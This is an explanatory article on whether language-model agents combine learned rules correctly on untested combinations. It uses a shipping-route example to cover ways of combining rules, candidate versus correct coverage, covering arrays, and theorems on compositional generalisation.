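# Do language-model agents combine the rules they learn? Compositional generalisation and the coverage to expect from it

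## Rules, conditions and the ways rules combine

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, chooses actions such as booking a shipment, changing a reservation or editing a file. Such agents usually work under rules, some written by operators as instructions and others learned from training or from the agent's own successes and failures. People tend to write, teach and test rules one at a time, but a single order can meet the conditions of three rules or ten. The number of possible combinations roughly doubles with each added rule, so nobody can train or test an agent on all of them. Compositional generalisation means getting untrained combinations right by working them out from their parts. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether neural networks do this. The answer also matters to anyone who deploys an agent, because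 it determines how far good results on tested cases carry over to the rest.

Take an agent that chooses routes for a shipping company and knows three rules:

- if the cargo is hazardous, use a certified port;
- if the cargo is bound for Asia, go through the company's hub;
- if the cargo is urgent, take the fastest route.

Each of these is an atomic rule, which pairs one condition with one required action or constraint. A conditional policy maps every combination of conditions to what the agent should do. Here it has eight entries, including the one for an order to which no rule applies. An order for hazardous goods to Asia is a joint case because two atomic rules apply to it. If the agent's training covered hazardous cargo and Asia-bound cargo but never cargo that was both, that joint case is also a held-out combination.

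Suppose, for simplicity, that the company has the same six kinds of route to every destination, that longer journeys cost less, and that the agent takes the cheapest route the rules allow.

| Journey | Stops on the way |
|---|---|
| 9 days | neither the hub nor a certified port |
| 12 days | the hub |
| 14 days | a certified port |
| 18 days | the hub, then a certified port |
| 20 days | a certified port, then the hub |
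| 26 days | a certified port |

The answer is clear when only one condition applies. Hazardous cargo takes 26 days, Asia-bound cargo 20 and urgent cargo 9. But the three rules alone do not determine where an order should go if it is hazardous, bound for Asia and urgent.

### Five ways of combining

If all three rules must hold at once, the route must include both a certified port and the hub, and an urgent order should take the quicker of the two routes that do, which takes 18 days. That route was not the answer to any of the single-condition orders, so an agent that has stored answers instead of constraints cannot find it. This assumes that "the fastest route" means the fastest one that meets the other two rules. Taken literally, it is always the 9-day route, and then no route obeys all three rules. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple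 Constraints Composition*, call this type of combination, where every rule must hold, "And". One of their examples is a news summary that must be in bullet points and under 100 words.

A company might instead rank its rules, with safety above destination and destination above speed. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) describes an agent with almost this ranking. The condition labels SAFE, ASIA and FAST are in three separate tiers, and where it can, the software sorts the applicable rules and uses the solution attached to the highest. For the shipping order, this applies only the certified-port rule and gives the 26-day route, which is slow for urgent goods. In a milder kind of priority, a higher rule overrides a lower one only where the two conflict. Defeasible logic, a family of logics for rules that other rules can override, works this way. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal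 Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of it to encode laws for robots. In that version, the conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions, while the conclusion of a defeasible rule may fail if a conflicting rule of higher rank also applies. Using a certified port does not conflict with using the hub, so under this kind of priority the order takes the 18-day route. A ranking is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether a higher rule overrides all lower rules or only those that conflict with it.

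*Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) lists some common policies for ranking rules: prefer the more specific rule, the more authoritative (national law over state law), the more recent, or the more reliable. These policies can give different rankings, for instance when a new general rule conflicts with an old specific one.

An exception instead limits when a rule applies. If Asia-bound cargo goes through the hub unless it is urgent, the hub rule drops out of the order above and the other two rules pick the 14-day route. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), which translates statutes into a form that a computer can execute, splits such a rule into a general branch, which applies only if the exception's trigger is absent, and an exception branch, which applies only if it is present. The two branches never apply together, so they don't need to be ranked. If exceptions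 overlap, however, a case that triggers two of them may need its own branch, which somebody has to write by hand.

Rules can also apply in sequence. If hazardous goods must pass through the certified port before they reach the hub, the right answer is the 20-day route, which makes the same kinds of stop as the 18-day route but in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues call this "Chain" and note that each step may depend on the previous step's output.

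The last way to combine rules is to let a condition decide which ones apply. Suppose the hub has its own inspectors, and the policy is to check the destination first. Orders for Asia follow the hub rule and the speed rule, and all other orders follow the certified-port rule and the speed rule. The order then takes 12 days without stopping at a certified port, which is correct. Wen and colleagues call this "Selection", and branches can nest inside branches. They counted the types of combination in 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a large chat service. The everyday instructions were relatively simple, but the professional ones included branching and nesting, which earlier benchmarks had rarely tested.

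Designers of access-control software, which decides who may do what in a computer system, keep the rules separate from the method of combining them. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language* (version 4 draft, 2024), a policy consists of rules plus a named combining algorithm, and a single rule is not supposed to decide a request by itself. Suppose the certified-port rule rejects the 12-day route and the hub rule accepts it. The deny-overrides algorithm refuses the route, permit-overrides allows it, and under first-applicable the result depends on which rule is listed first. So the shipping agent needs to know the combining method as well as its three rules, and training on one rule at a time provides no information about that method.

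### Where a learned rule can live

To say that an agent has "learned" a rule can mean quite different things, depending on where the rule is.

The rule may be in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Here "learned" means that after enough examples the model routes hazardous cargo correctly. Nobody can simply read the rule from the weights, so the evidence for it is the model's behaviour. When the model gets a case wrong where more than one rule applies, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks a rule or failed to combine the rules it has.

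The rule may instead be in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. Wen and colleagues test rules of this kind. The model can read the wording, so if it fails on a joint case, it has failed to notice, apply or combine the rules. But it has learned the rules only in a loose sense, because it loses them when the prompt is removed.

A third possibility is an external memory, such as a file or database that the agent's software consults. Shahmansoori's agent, PRECEPT, records a rule after an action succeeds and later finds it by an exact match on the condition labels, which the designers of each task domain supply in advance. A rule counts as learned if its entry exists. Shahmansoori contrasts this with keeping notes in ordinary language, which the model has to reinterpret each time, and with reinforcement learning (training by reward), where changing a rule requires retraining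 the model. Avoiding both is a real advantage, but it complicates the evidence. If ordinary code looks up the rules and ranks them, the language model may have contributed very little to a right answer on a joint case. PRECEPT uses the model when the ranking leaves a tie or the software cannot apply the top rule directly.

### Composing and memorising

If the agent sends the hazardous, Asia-bound, urgent order by the correct route, it may have derived the answer from the rules, or it may have recalled that exact case from training. One correct answer is not enough to tell which happened. Three rules produce only seven combinations in which at least one rule applies (2^N − 1 for N rules), and a system could easily store all seven.

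The argument over whether neural networks compose at all took its modern form in 1988. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, described human language as systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences goes together with the ability to understand certain others. No native English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Since real speakers do not have such gaps, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must be made of reusable parts. The neural networks of the time learned from how often things occurred together, and nothing in that process ruled the gaps out. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but objected that being a network did not in itself guarantee systematicity.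 They also noted that composition works only insofar as a part contributes the same thing wherever it occurs, which the words in "kicked the bucket" do not. Composition fails for the same reason when a shipping rule has an unwritten exception.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of a language with only four sentences. A system that listed all four would behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four. The shipping company doesn't need that explanation. A complete list would serve it as well as a grammar, but the list grows too fast to be practical.

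The usual way to tell recall from composition is to hold some combinations back. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the conditions formally. Let P be the set of basic parts, R the set of ways to combine them, and C the set of combination types, each of which pairs some parts with a way of combining them. A proper test requires

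C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train.

No combination type occurs in both training and test, but every part and every way of combining parts in the test also occurs in training. For the shipping agent, training might cover each rule alone, hazardous cargo to Asia, and urgent cargo to Asia; the test is then hazardous urgent cargo going elsewhere. Training must show how rules combine because, without any joint cases, the agent would have to guess between the 14-day route, which satisfies both rules, and the 26-day route, which follows from the safety rule alone. In *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) distinguish this kind of test from tests of productivity, which use combinations longer than any in training, and tests of overgeneralisation, which concern the conflict between a rule and its exceptions.

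*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the first widely used test of this sort. A network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" or "walk and turn left" into sequences of actions; 13 words yield 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then a standard design for language, from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had seen. With a random fifth of the commands held out, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When training stopped at sequences of 22 actions and the test began at 24, the best score was 20.8%. In the hardest version, training included "jump" only by itself but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination, and the network then had to carry out commands like "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%. The same procedure with "turn left" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni think this is because the left-turn action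 also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jump action occurs only in the bare command. Adding composed examples of "jump" to the training data helped only gradually. Eight of them brought the score to 38.3%, sixteen to 77.8% and thirty-two to 88.4%. A network that had found a general rule for "twice" would not improve this way.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that some SCAN tests were too easy, since very simple models could do well on them without composing anything. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two follow-up studies. In one, new splits that rearranged familiar words produced considerably more evidence of generalisation, though the experimenters still judged that the networks did not learn compositionally. In the other, convolutional networks scored better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. In 2023 Lake and Baroni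 reported human-like systematicity from a network they had trained on many small invented languages, with examples of each language supplied in the input. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) re-examined that network's data and found that, ignoring which made-up word stood for which operation, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of operations that had already appeared in training. Recall could therefore account for much of the success. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the same model struggled with rules even slightly outside its training distribution.

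Pretrained language models pose a more basic difficulty. Developers seldom publish the full training text, so an outsider cannot check that C_train and C_test have nothing in common. Even if an experimenter keeps a combination out of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), the model may have met it earlier. SCAN, for example, has long been on a public code repository. Earlier exposure can inflate a score but hardly explains a poor one, and some scores are still poor. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on SCAN and obtained 12% and 18% on the longer sequences, and 69% and 78% on "turn left". Reinforcement learning raised the scores to at most 23% on the longer sequences and 79% on "turn left". When the fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure that was frequent in training. These results show that exposure to a vast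 amount of text had not, by itself, made the two models reliable at a task with a vocabulary of 13 words. Both models are small and date from 2024, so stronger models may do better.

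## How many combinations a set of rules produces, and how many can be right

If an agent knows all its rules, only the combinations are in doubt. Each rule's condition either holds or does not, so N rules produce 2^N − 1 combinations, excluding orders to which no rule applies. Eight rules produce 255 combinations, including 28 pairs and 56 triples, and twenty rules produce 1,048,575. Checking one combination a minute without a break would take a little over four hours for eight rules and about two years for twenty.

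These figures are upper limits, because some conditions exclude each other. If three of the eight conditions name different destinations and an order can have only one destination, 127 combinations remain. Most combinations contain many conditions. With twenty compatible conditions, only 190 combinations are pairs, while 184,756 contain exactly ten conditions. Unless an agent's success on pairs carries over to larger combinations, handling every pair correctly covers about 0.02% of all combinations.

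### What a claim of coverage counts

A developer who says an agent "covers" 255 combinations may mean only that it produces some answer for each. The share of combinations with an answer is the agent's candidate coverage. The share with the right answer is its correct coverage, which can be far lower.

Take an agent that ranks safety above destination and destination above speed, and that follows only the highest-ranking rule that applies. Suppose the company actually wants every applicable rule to hold. The agent gets the three single-condition orders right, but on the joint cases it does this:

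| Order | Agent's route | Right route |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, to Asia | 26 days | 20 days |
| Hazardous, urgent | 26 days | 14 days |
| To Asia, urgent | 20 days | 12 days |
| Hazardous, to Asia, urgent | 26 days | 18 days |

The agent's candidate coverage is seven out of seven, but its correct coverage is three out of seven. It applies each rule correctly on its own but gets every joint case wrong because it combines the rules the wrong way. An agent with eight rules that was right only on single conditions would answer all 255 combinations and get 8 of them (3%) right.

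Counting subsets of the rules shows only how many candidate combinations there are, since the count would be the same whatever the agent answered. Shahmansoori's theorem that N learned rules can cover up to 2^N − 1 cases also counts candidates. Under the theorem, their correctness depends on further conditions, such as a ranking that matches the domain's real priorities.

Training coverage describes which rules, positions and pairings of rules appear in the data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines the t-way coverage of a data set as the share of all valid combinations of t values that appear in it. For pairings, t is 2. Two yes-or-no conditions can take four pairs of values (both hold, neither holds, or only one of them does). Three conditions form three pairs, so they have twelve pairs of values. The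 training set in the earlier example, with each shipping rule alone, hazardous cargo to Asia and urgent cargo to Asia, includes eleven of the twelve and lacks only hazardous together with urgent, the held-out combination.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) measures the proportion of combinations in one data set that are missing from another, which detects this gap better. For example, an order for hazardous urgent cargo to Europe has three pairs of values, one of which is missing from training. Both measures can show that a case is new, but not whether the agent will get it right.

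### When the parts determine the joint answer

Whether the right answers for combinations of rules follow from the individual rules depends on how much of the policy is specified only for combinations. One can measure this by scoring each route and having the agent take the one with the highest score. Longer journeys cost less, so each route starts with one point per day. A route that breaks the certified-port rule loses 100 points if the cargo is hazardous, and a route that avoids the hub loses 100 points if the cargo is bound for Asia. If the cargo is urgent, each route loses two points per day, so the agent favours shorter journeys instead of longer ones.

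| Route | Starting score | If hazardous | If to Asia | If urgent | Total if all three hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days, neither stop | 9 | −100 | −100 | −18 | −209 |
| 12 days, hub | 12 | −100 | 0 | −24 | −112 |
| 14 days, certified port | 14 | 0 | −100 | −28 | −114 |
| 18 days, hub then port | 18 | 0 | 0 | −36 | −18 |
| 20 days, port then hub | 20 | 0 | 0 | −40 | −20 |
| 26 days, certified port | 26 | 0 | −100 | −52 | −126 |

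The agent needs four numbers per route. Adding them gives the right route for all eight possible orders, including the 18-day route for the order that meets all three conditions.

An interaction is a joint case whose right answer cannot be worked out from the separate answers of its rules. The order with all three conditions is an interaction if the answers are routes, because the 18-day route is not the answer for any single condition, whereas it is not one if the answers are scores, because the scores can be added. An agent that has learned why each route is good or bad can therefore manage with far fewer examples than one that has learned only which route to take.

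Now add an exception: urgent cargo for Asia may skip the hub. Routes without the hub get their 100 points back when both conditions hold, an adjustment that no single-condition order reveals. For the order with all three conditions, the 14-day route rises from −114 to −14 and beats the 18-day route. The exception adds an interaction of order two to the scores, since it takes two conditions to produce it. Someone who knows a route's scores for the smaller orders can still calculate its score f for the full one. With H for hazardous, A for Asia and U for urgent,

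f(HAU) = f(HA) + f(HU) + f(AU) − f(H) − f(A) − f(U) + f(none).

For the 14-day route this is −86 − 14 − 14 − 14 + 86 + 14 + 14 = −14, as it should be.

The same thing works for any number of conditions. Any score can be written as a sum of contributions, one for each subset of the conditions that hold:

f(S) = Σ a(T), over all subsets T of S.

Mathematicians call the contributions a(T) the Möbius coefficients of the score. To find one, measure the score with exactly the conditions in T present, then subtract the contributions of all smaller subsets. If no interaction involves more than t conditions, every contribution from a larger subset is zero, and the number left to find is

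C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,t),

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i conditions out of N. With eight conditions and interactions between at most two, this comes to 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 values, which fix all 256 scores of a route. With twenty conditions it comes to 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 values, which fix more than a million. Allowing interactions between three conditions raises the numbers to 93 and 1,351.

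These counts assume exact measurements of each score. An agent usually learns much less, perhaps only that a route was acceptable, and the feedback is sometimes wrong. When examples are random and noisy, the amount of data limits which interactions anyone can detect. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) works out this limit for functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as the indicators a lender records about an applicant. In one of its examples, the sample is large enough to estimate all interactions of order two, but order three would add far more coefficients than there are observations.

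The task is easier if few interactions exist, even if nobody knows beforehand where they are. Kang (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, considers functions with K non-zero contributions, each involving at most t of n inputs, and finds all the contributions with a number of measurements that grows as K × t × log n. Kang also reports that many real-world functions have few interactions, and mostly small ones. Few measurements are enough because one measurement with many conditions present adds up many contributions at once. The method in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) splits the contributions into groups and drops any group whose sum is zero. This is safe only if contributions within a group don't cancel out, so the method could miss two exceptions with exactly opposite effects. Both methods need to choose which combinations to measure, whereas an agent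 in service has to take the orders that come in.

At the other extreme, joint answers may be arbitrary. Suppose the company's insurer accepts hazardous urgent cargo for Asia only on the 26-day route. This clause does not affect the other seven possible orders, so an agent that has seen all seven cannot tell which of the six routes is right for the eighth. If every joint case is like this, the agent needs an example of each one, and a failure to generalise would not be a fault in the agent. Most companies' policies presumably lie between the two extremes. A developer could estimate roughly where by counting the exceptions that mention two conditions, three conditions and so on.

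### Strict success when each rule can fail

So far we have assumed that the agent applies each rule without error. Suppose instead that it satisfies each applicable rule with probability p, regardless of which other rules apply, and that failures are independent. Its strict success on an order with k conditions, the probability that it satisfies all k applicable rules, is then p^k. With p = 0.95, strict success is 90% for two rules, 66% for eight and 36% for twenty.

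To average over all combinations, note that C(N,k) of them contain exactly k conditions. The mean strict success is therefore

[C(N,1)p + C(N,2)p² + … + C(N,N)p^N] / (2^N − 1).

By the binomial theorem, the sum in the brackets would equal (1 + p)^N if it also included the term for k = 0, which is 1. So the mean is

((1 + p)^N − 1) / (2^N − 1).

For p = 0.95 this gives about 82% with eight rules and about 60% with twenty. These figures come from arithmetic, not from measurements of any agent. Two developers could honestly describe the same agent as 95% and as 60% reliable if one quoted success per rule and the other quoted strict success over all combinations of twenty rules.

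Small changes in p have a large effect. Shahmansoori uses an independence model of this type to predict that agents which reinterpret written notes will make an error in 94.4% of cases with ten conditions, which corresponds to a success rate of about 75% per condition. At 95% per condition, the same model gives an error rate of 40%.

The mean also counts each combination once, although some are much more common than others. If each of twenty conditions holds for one order in ten, independently of the rest, most orders meet no more than two or three conditions. Strict success on the orders that meet at least one is then about 89% instead of 60%. To estimate success on its ordinary traffic, a company should weight each combination by how often it occurs in real orders. If the company is worried about a rare but serious mistake, either average may hide it.

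Independence is a strong assumption too. Suppose the agent fails to open the attachment that lists an order's special conditions once in every twenty orders, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Success on each rule is 95%, and so is strict success, however many rules apply, because all the failures fall on the same orders. If failures on different rules always fall on different orders, eight rules with a 5% failure rate each cause failures on 40% of the orders, and strict success is 60%. With twenty rules it can drop to zero. The average success per rule is the same in all these cases, so a developer cannot use it to determine which one applies. Experiments with growing lists of rules, covered later, provide some measurements of how failures cluster.

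The other assumption was that p stays the same as rules are added. Suppose p starts at 95% with one rule and falls by one percentage point with each further rule. With eight rules, p is 88%, and strict success on all eight is 36% instead of 66%. The mean over all 255 combinations drops from 82% to 71%. This decline can look like a failure to combine rules, although it might come from a longer prompt or a harder order. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter has to measure success on each rule both alone and in combination with the others.

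Arif and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, describe a way to check the independence assumption for models that classify images and text. They alter the inputs, for example by blurring, brightening or zooming, and record how often a model still gives the correct label. In their worked example, three changes applied separately give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the changes act independently, applying all three together should give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. They propose using a chi-squared test to compare the results for pairs of changes with the products of the single results, and relying on products for triples if the pairs agree. It is plausible that products will hold for triples when they hold for pairs, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose an agent satisfies each of two rules half the time, independently, and satisfies a third rule exactly when it has satisfied only one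 of the other two. Every pair of successes is independent, yet the agent never satisfies all three rules.

Because changes may also interact, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, on results for single changes and pairs. They then used it to predict results for 125 unseen triples, which combined three kinds of change at up to five strengths each. Over 90% of its predictions, including those for the training data, were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy. When all three changes were severe, the error in average accuracy was at most about 0.11 on any of the five tasks. For these models, results for single changes and pairs seem to be enough to predict average accuracy fairly well. However, these changes are distortions that should not affect the right answer, whereas an additional rule often changes it.

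### Covering arrays

Software engineers have long had the same problem, since a program with twenty on-off settings has over a million configurations. They usually test every pair or triple of settings and cover larger combinations only by chance. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every choice of t settings appears with every possible combination of values at least once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in which five tests cover all pairs of four on-off settings, while testing every configuration would take sixteen.

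For all pairs of eight yes-or-no conditions, six tests are enough, and no smaller number will do, according to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. Their construction yields, for instance, these six orders:

| Test order | Conditions that hold |
|---|---|
| First | none |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Third | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| Fourth | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
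| Fifth | 2, 4, 6, 7 |
| Sixth | 3, 5, 6, 8 |

This works because each condition holds in exactly three of the last five orders, and no two conditions hold in the same three. Two sets of three out of five must overlap, so any two conditions hold together at least once. Since the sets differ, each condition also holds at least once without the other. Neither condition holds in the first order.

The number of tests grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of conditions. By Lawrence and colleagues' formula for pairs, ten conditions still need only six tests, and twenty need eight. Larger combinations need more tests. With eight conditions, it takes 12 tests to cover all triples, 24 to cover all sets of four, between 48 and 52 to cover all sets of five, and 85 to cover all sets of six, which is about a third of the 256 possible orders.

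Stopping at pairs or triples makes sense only if few faults need more conditions than that. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 109 medical device recalls whose records showed how many conditions had to coincide for the device to fail. Testing all pairs of settings could have found 97% of these faults, and none needed more than four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. They also examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that a single value triggered 67% of the failures in the NASA application, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. However, they warn that pairwise testing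 can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more. Later NIST guidance reports no failure that involved more than six factors.

This is good evidence about ordinary software, but it has gaps. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 had too little detail to be used, and people are least likely to notice and report faults with very rare triggers. It is also unclear whether the pattern should hold for language models. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* illustrates a two-condition fault with one "if" statement inside another, and programmers seldom nest such statements very deeply. Nobody writes the branches of a neural network by hand, so there is no similar reason to expect its failures to depend on few conditions.

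Even if the pattern did hold, a covering array would guarantee only that certain inputs occur in the tests. NIST describes combinatorial coverage as a static property of the test set, so it would be the same if the agent failed every test. Judging the results requires the expected output of each test, which NIST calls a test oracle. For the shipping agent, someone has to work out the right route even for an order that meets six conditions.

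Priorities among the rules cause a further problem. In the table above, conditions 1 and 2 hold together only in the second and third orders, and condition 3 holds in both of those as well. If the rule for condition 3 overrides all others, the agent can pass both tests without combining rules 1 and 2. Testing that pair requires an order in which conditions 1 and 2 hold and condition 3 does not, which a covering array for triples would include. If there are several high-ranking rules, the tests need to cover still larger combinations. A covering array varies which conditions hold but not the order in which they arise, so rules that apply in sequence need separate treatment. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as an agent's usually does.

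### Combinatorial tests of learned models

Several groups have applied covering arrays to machine learning. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used combinatorial coverage to choose images of handwritten digits, both for test sets that stress a model and for training sets that made it more robust. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes LV-CIT, a method that comes closer to joint cases. It tests models that attach several labels to one image, and its tests include every combination of a given number of label values. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) applies covering arrays to the objects that a simulated car has to recognise. It notes that a fault may need more conditions than the array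 covers, so testers typically add other methods such as random tests.

The most direct evidence on what such arrays miss comes from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of four models that answer written questions about images. Wan and Wang degraded the images in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They tested each of 1,500 questions with all 40 single changes and all 400 combinations of an image change with a question change, so they knew exactly which failures any smaller set of these tests would have missed.

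For the two Qwen models, between 26% and 29% of the questions that passed every single-change test failed under at least one combination, yet fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests of combinations on those questions failed. The two figures measure different things, much as the 95% and 60% did for the agent with twenty rules. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, so few of them were due to chance. Wan and Wang also point out that two models can have the same accuracy on every combination and still differ in how many questions are affected, depending on whether the errors are concentrated in a few questions or spread over many.

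Pairwise covering arrays of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions, while starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68% in the same number of tests. Part of the reason is that the arrays treated the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the question change as four separate factors. A failure that occurs only with one level of blur and one level of typing error involves all four, so an array that covers every pair may not include it. Treating each combination of type and strength as a single value would guarantee its inclusion, but would require all 400 combinations of image and question changes. A developer who tests an agent's rules also has to choose how to divide a situation into conditions, and that choice determines what "every pair" covers.

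Wan and Wang's most effective method ranked the combinations by how often they had caused other models to fail on different images. Running 25 tests in that order found about 80% of the affected questions. A developer who has logged an earlier agent's failures on joint cases could rank new tests in the same way, though rules may not behave like blurred images, and the remaining fifth may not be harmless.

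## Theorems on learning from some combinations and generalising to the rest

An agent that gets every training case right may get every held-out combination wrong, because many policies agree on the training cases and differ elsewhere. Any proof that a learner will generalise therefore needs assumptions about how the parts combine, which cases the learner sees, or which functions it can represent. A theorem applies to an agent with written rules only if its assumptions hold for that agent.

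### What the training set has to include

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider outputs of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each z describes one component, each φ turns a description into an intermediate result, and the composition function C combines the results. In the main example, z₁ and z₂ describe two small shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ draw them, and C lays one drawing over the other. A training set has compositional support if every value a component can take in the test also occurs somewhere in training. This is a weak requirement, since one shape can stay fixed while the other varies. Sufficient support is stricter because it also requires the other components to vary enough to reveal each component's whole contribution. If the front shape always hides the same part of the back shape, no learner can learn what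 that part looks like.

Wiedemer and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, a learner that uses the true composition function and fits the training distribution exactly is also correct on every new combination. The proof also requires smooth functions and one starting point at which the learner's intermediate results are correct.

The known composition function does most of the work. The shipping agent could get its joint cases right from single-condition scores only because it knew that the scores add up. Otherwise, the same scores are equally compatible with the exception that lets urgent cargo for Asia skip the hub. (The theorem itself is about components that vary continuously, so yes-or-no conditions fall outside it, but for sums the reasoning is the same.)

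In an experiment with the two shapes, one shape stayed almost fixed in each training image. A network with the right composition function built in explained 95% of the variation across all combinations. A network of similar size without that function fitted the training images but did worse on the full set than always predicting the average image. Another version violated the sufficient support condition and still generalised well, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

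Training cases can include every rule and still fall into separate groups. Take four rules, for hazardous, urgent, Asia-bound and fragile cargo, which sometimes conflict, so that the agent has to know how much weight each one carries. Suppose a training order reveals only the ratio between the weights of two rules:

| Training orders | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| Hazardous and urgent | The certified-port rule has ten times the weight of the speed rule |
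| Fragile, to Asia | The hub rule has twice the weight of the fragile-cargo rule |

The agent has seen all four rules but cannot tell whether the certified-port rule outweighs the hub rule. One urgent order for Asia would settle this, because the agent could then work out every other ratio by multiplication. Two rules are linked if some training case contains both, and the training set has connected support if a chain of links joins every rule to every other. With eight rules, seven well-chosen pairs out of the 28 are enough. Links would help less if orders revealed only which of two rules wins. The agent might then learn that the hub rule beats the speed rule and still not know whether it beats the certified-port rule.

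In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug and colleagues (2024) use connected support in a setting where each task's parameters are a weighted sum of the parameters of a few modules. They prove that a learner can identify the modules from demonstrations alone, without learning an exponential number of combinations. The learner identifies them only up to a linear transformation, so it may store mixtures of the true modules, but it can rebuild any task from those mixtures.

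Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove similar results for models that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their simplest model adds up one contribution per token and transforms the total. For this model it is roughly enough that each position in the sequence takes all its possible values at some time in training. Their simplified transformer, a version of the design behind most language models, computes

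h(x₁, …, x_i) = ω((1/i) Σ_j ψ(x_i, x_j)),

where ψ is a contribution from the current token x_i together with a token x_j at or before it, and ω is a reversible output layer. The contributions now come from pairs, so training must include every pair of values. If it does, and if the true function has the same form and data are unlimited, a learner with no training error is also right on all other sequences, even longer ones. The proof first undoes ω, which shows that the learned and the true sums agree on the training sequences. Varying one token at a time then shows that the learned contributions are a linear transformation of the true ones, so the two sums agree on new sequences as well.

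Suppose an order lists "hazardous", "Asia" and "urgent" in that sequence. At the last word, the model averages contributions from "urgent" paired with each word so far. The agent can learn these contributions from orders with two conditions, without seeing all three together. But no contribution in the model depends on all three words at once. The theorem therefore assumes there are no interactions of order three, such as the insurer's clause for hazardous urgent cargo to Asia.

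The limit on what the learner can represent is essential, because a learner that can represent any function can represent one that equals f on the training cases and f + c on all others, with no training error. Ahuja and Mansouri note that training may never reach such a solution. In the experiments in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), standard networks did generalise as data and model size grew, provided that the training cases covered the task space well enough. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a condition for general networks that is meant to be necessary and sufficient: the network's structure must match the task's, and its internal representations must be unambiguous and minimal.

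### What a fixed representation can extend

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse kernel models, which keep a fixed representation of the input and learn only how to weight its features. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They prove that the model's answer to any input is then

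f(z) = Σ f_J(z_J),

where the sum runs over every group J of components whose values in z occurred together in some training case. The model can memorise any training set. On a new case, however, it can only add up what it learned about single components and about the partial combinations it has seen.

The order held out of the shipping agent's earlier training set is for hazardous urgent cargo going somewhere other than Asia. Training included both hazardous cargo and urgent cargo that was not going to Asia, so the model can use a value for each of those pairs, but it has none for hazardous and urgent together. The model can in principle find the correct 14-day route if the company's scores are additive, but it has no way to apply an exception for hazardous urgent cargo if the company has one.

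Some relations are completely out of reach. Suppose an agent has to tell whether two ports are in the same customs zone, where A and C belong to one zone and D and F to another. For pairs of ports that it has not seen together, the model's answer is f₁(first port) + f₂(second port), and therefore

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

The two pairs on the left should get positive scores ("same zone") and the two on the right negative scores, which is impossible. Training on A with B and B with C doesn't help, although a person could infer from those pairs that A and C belong together.

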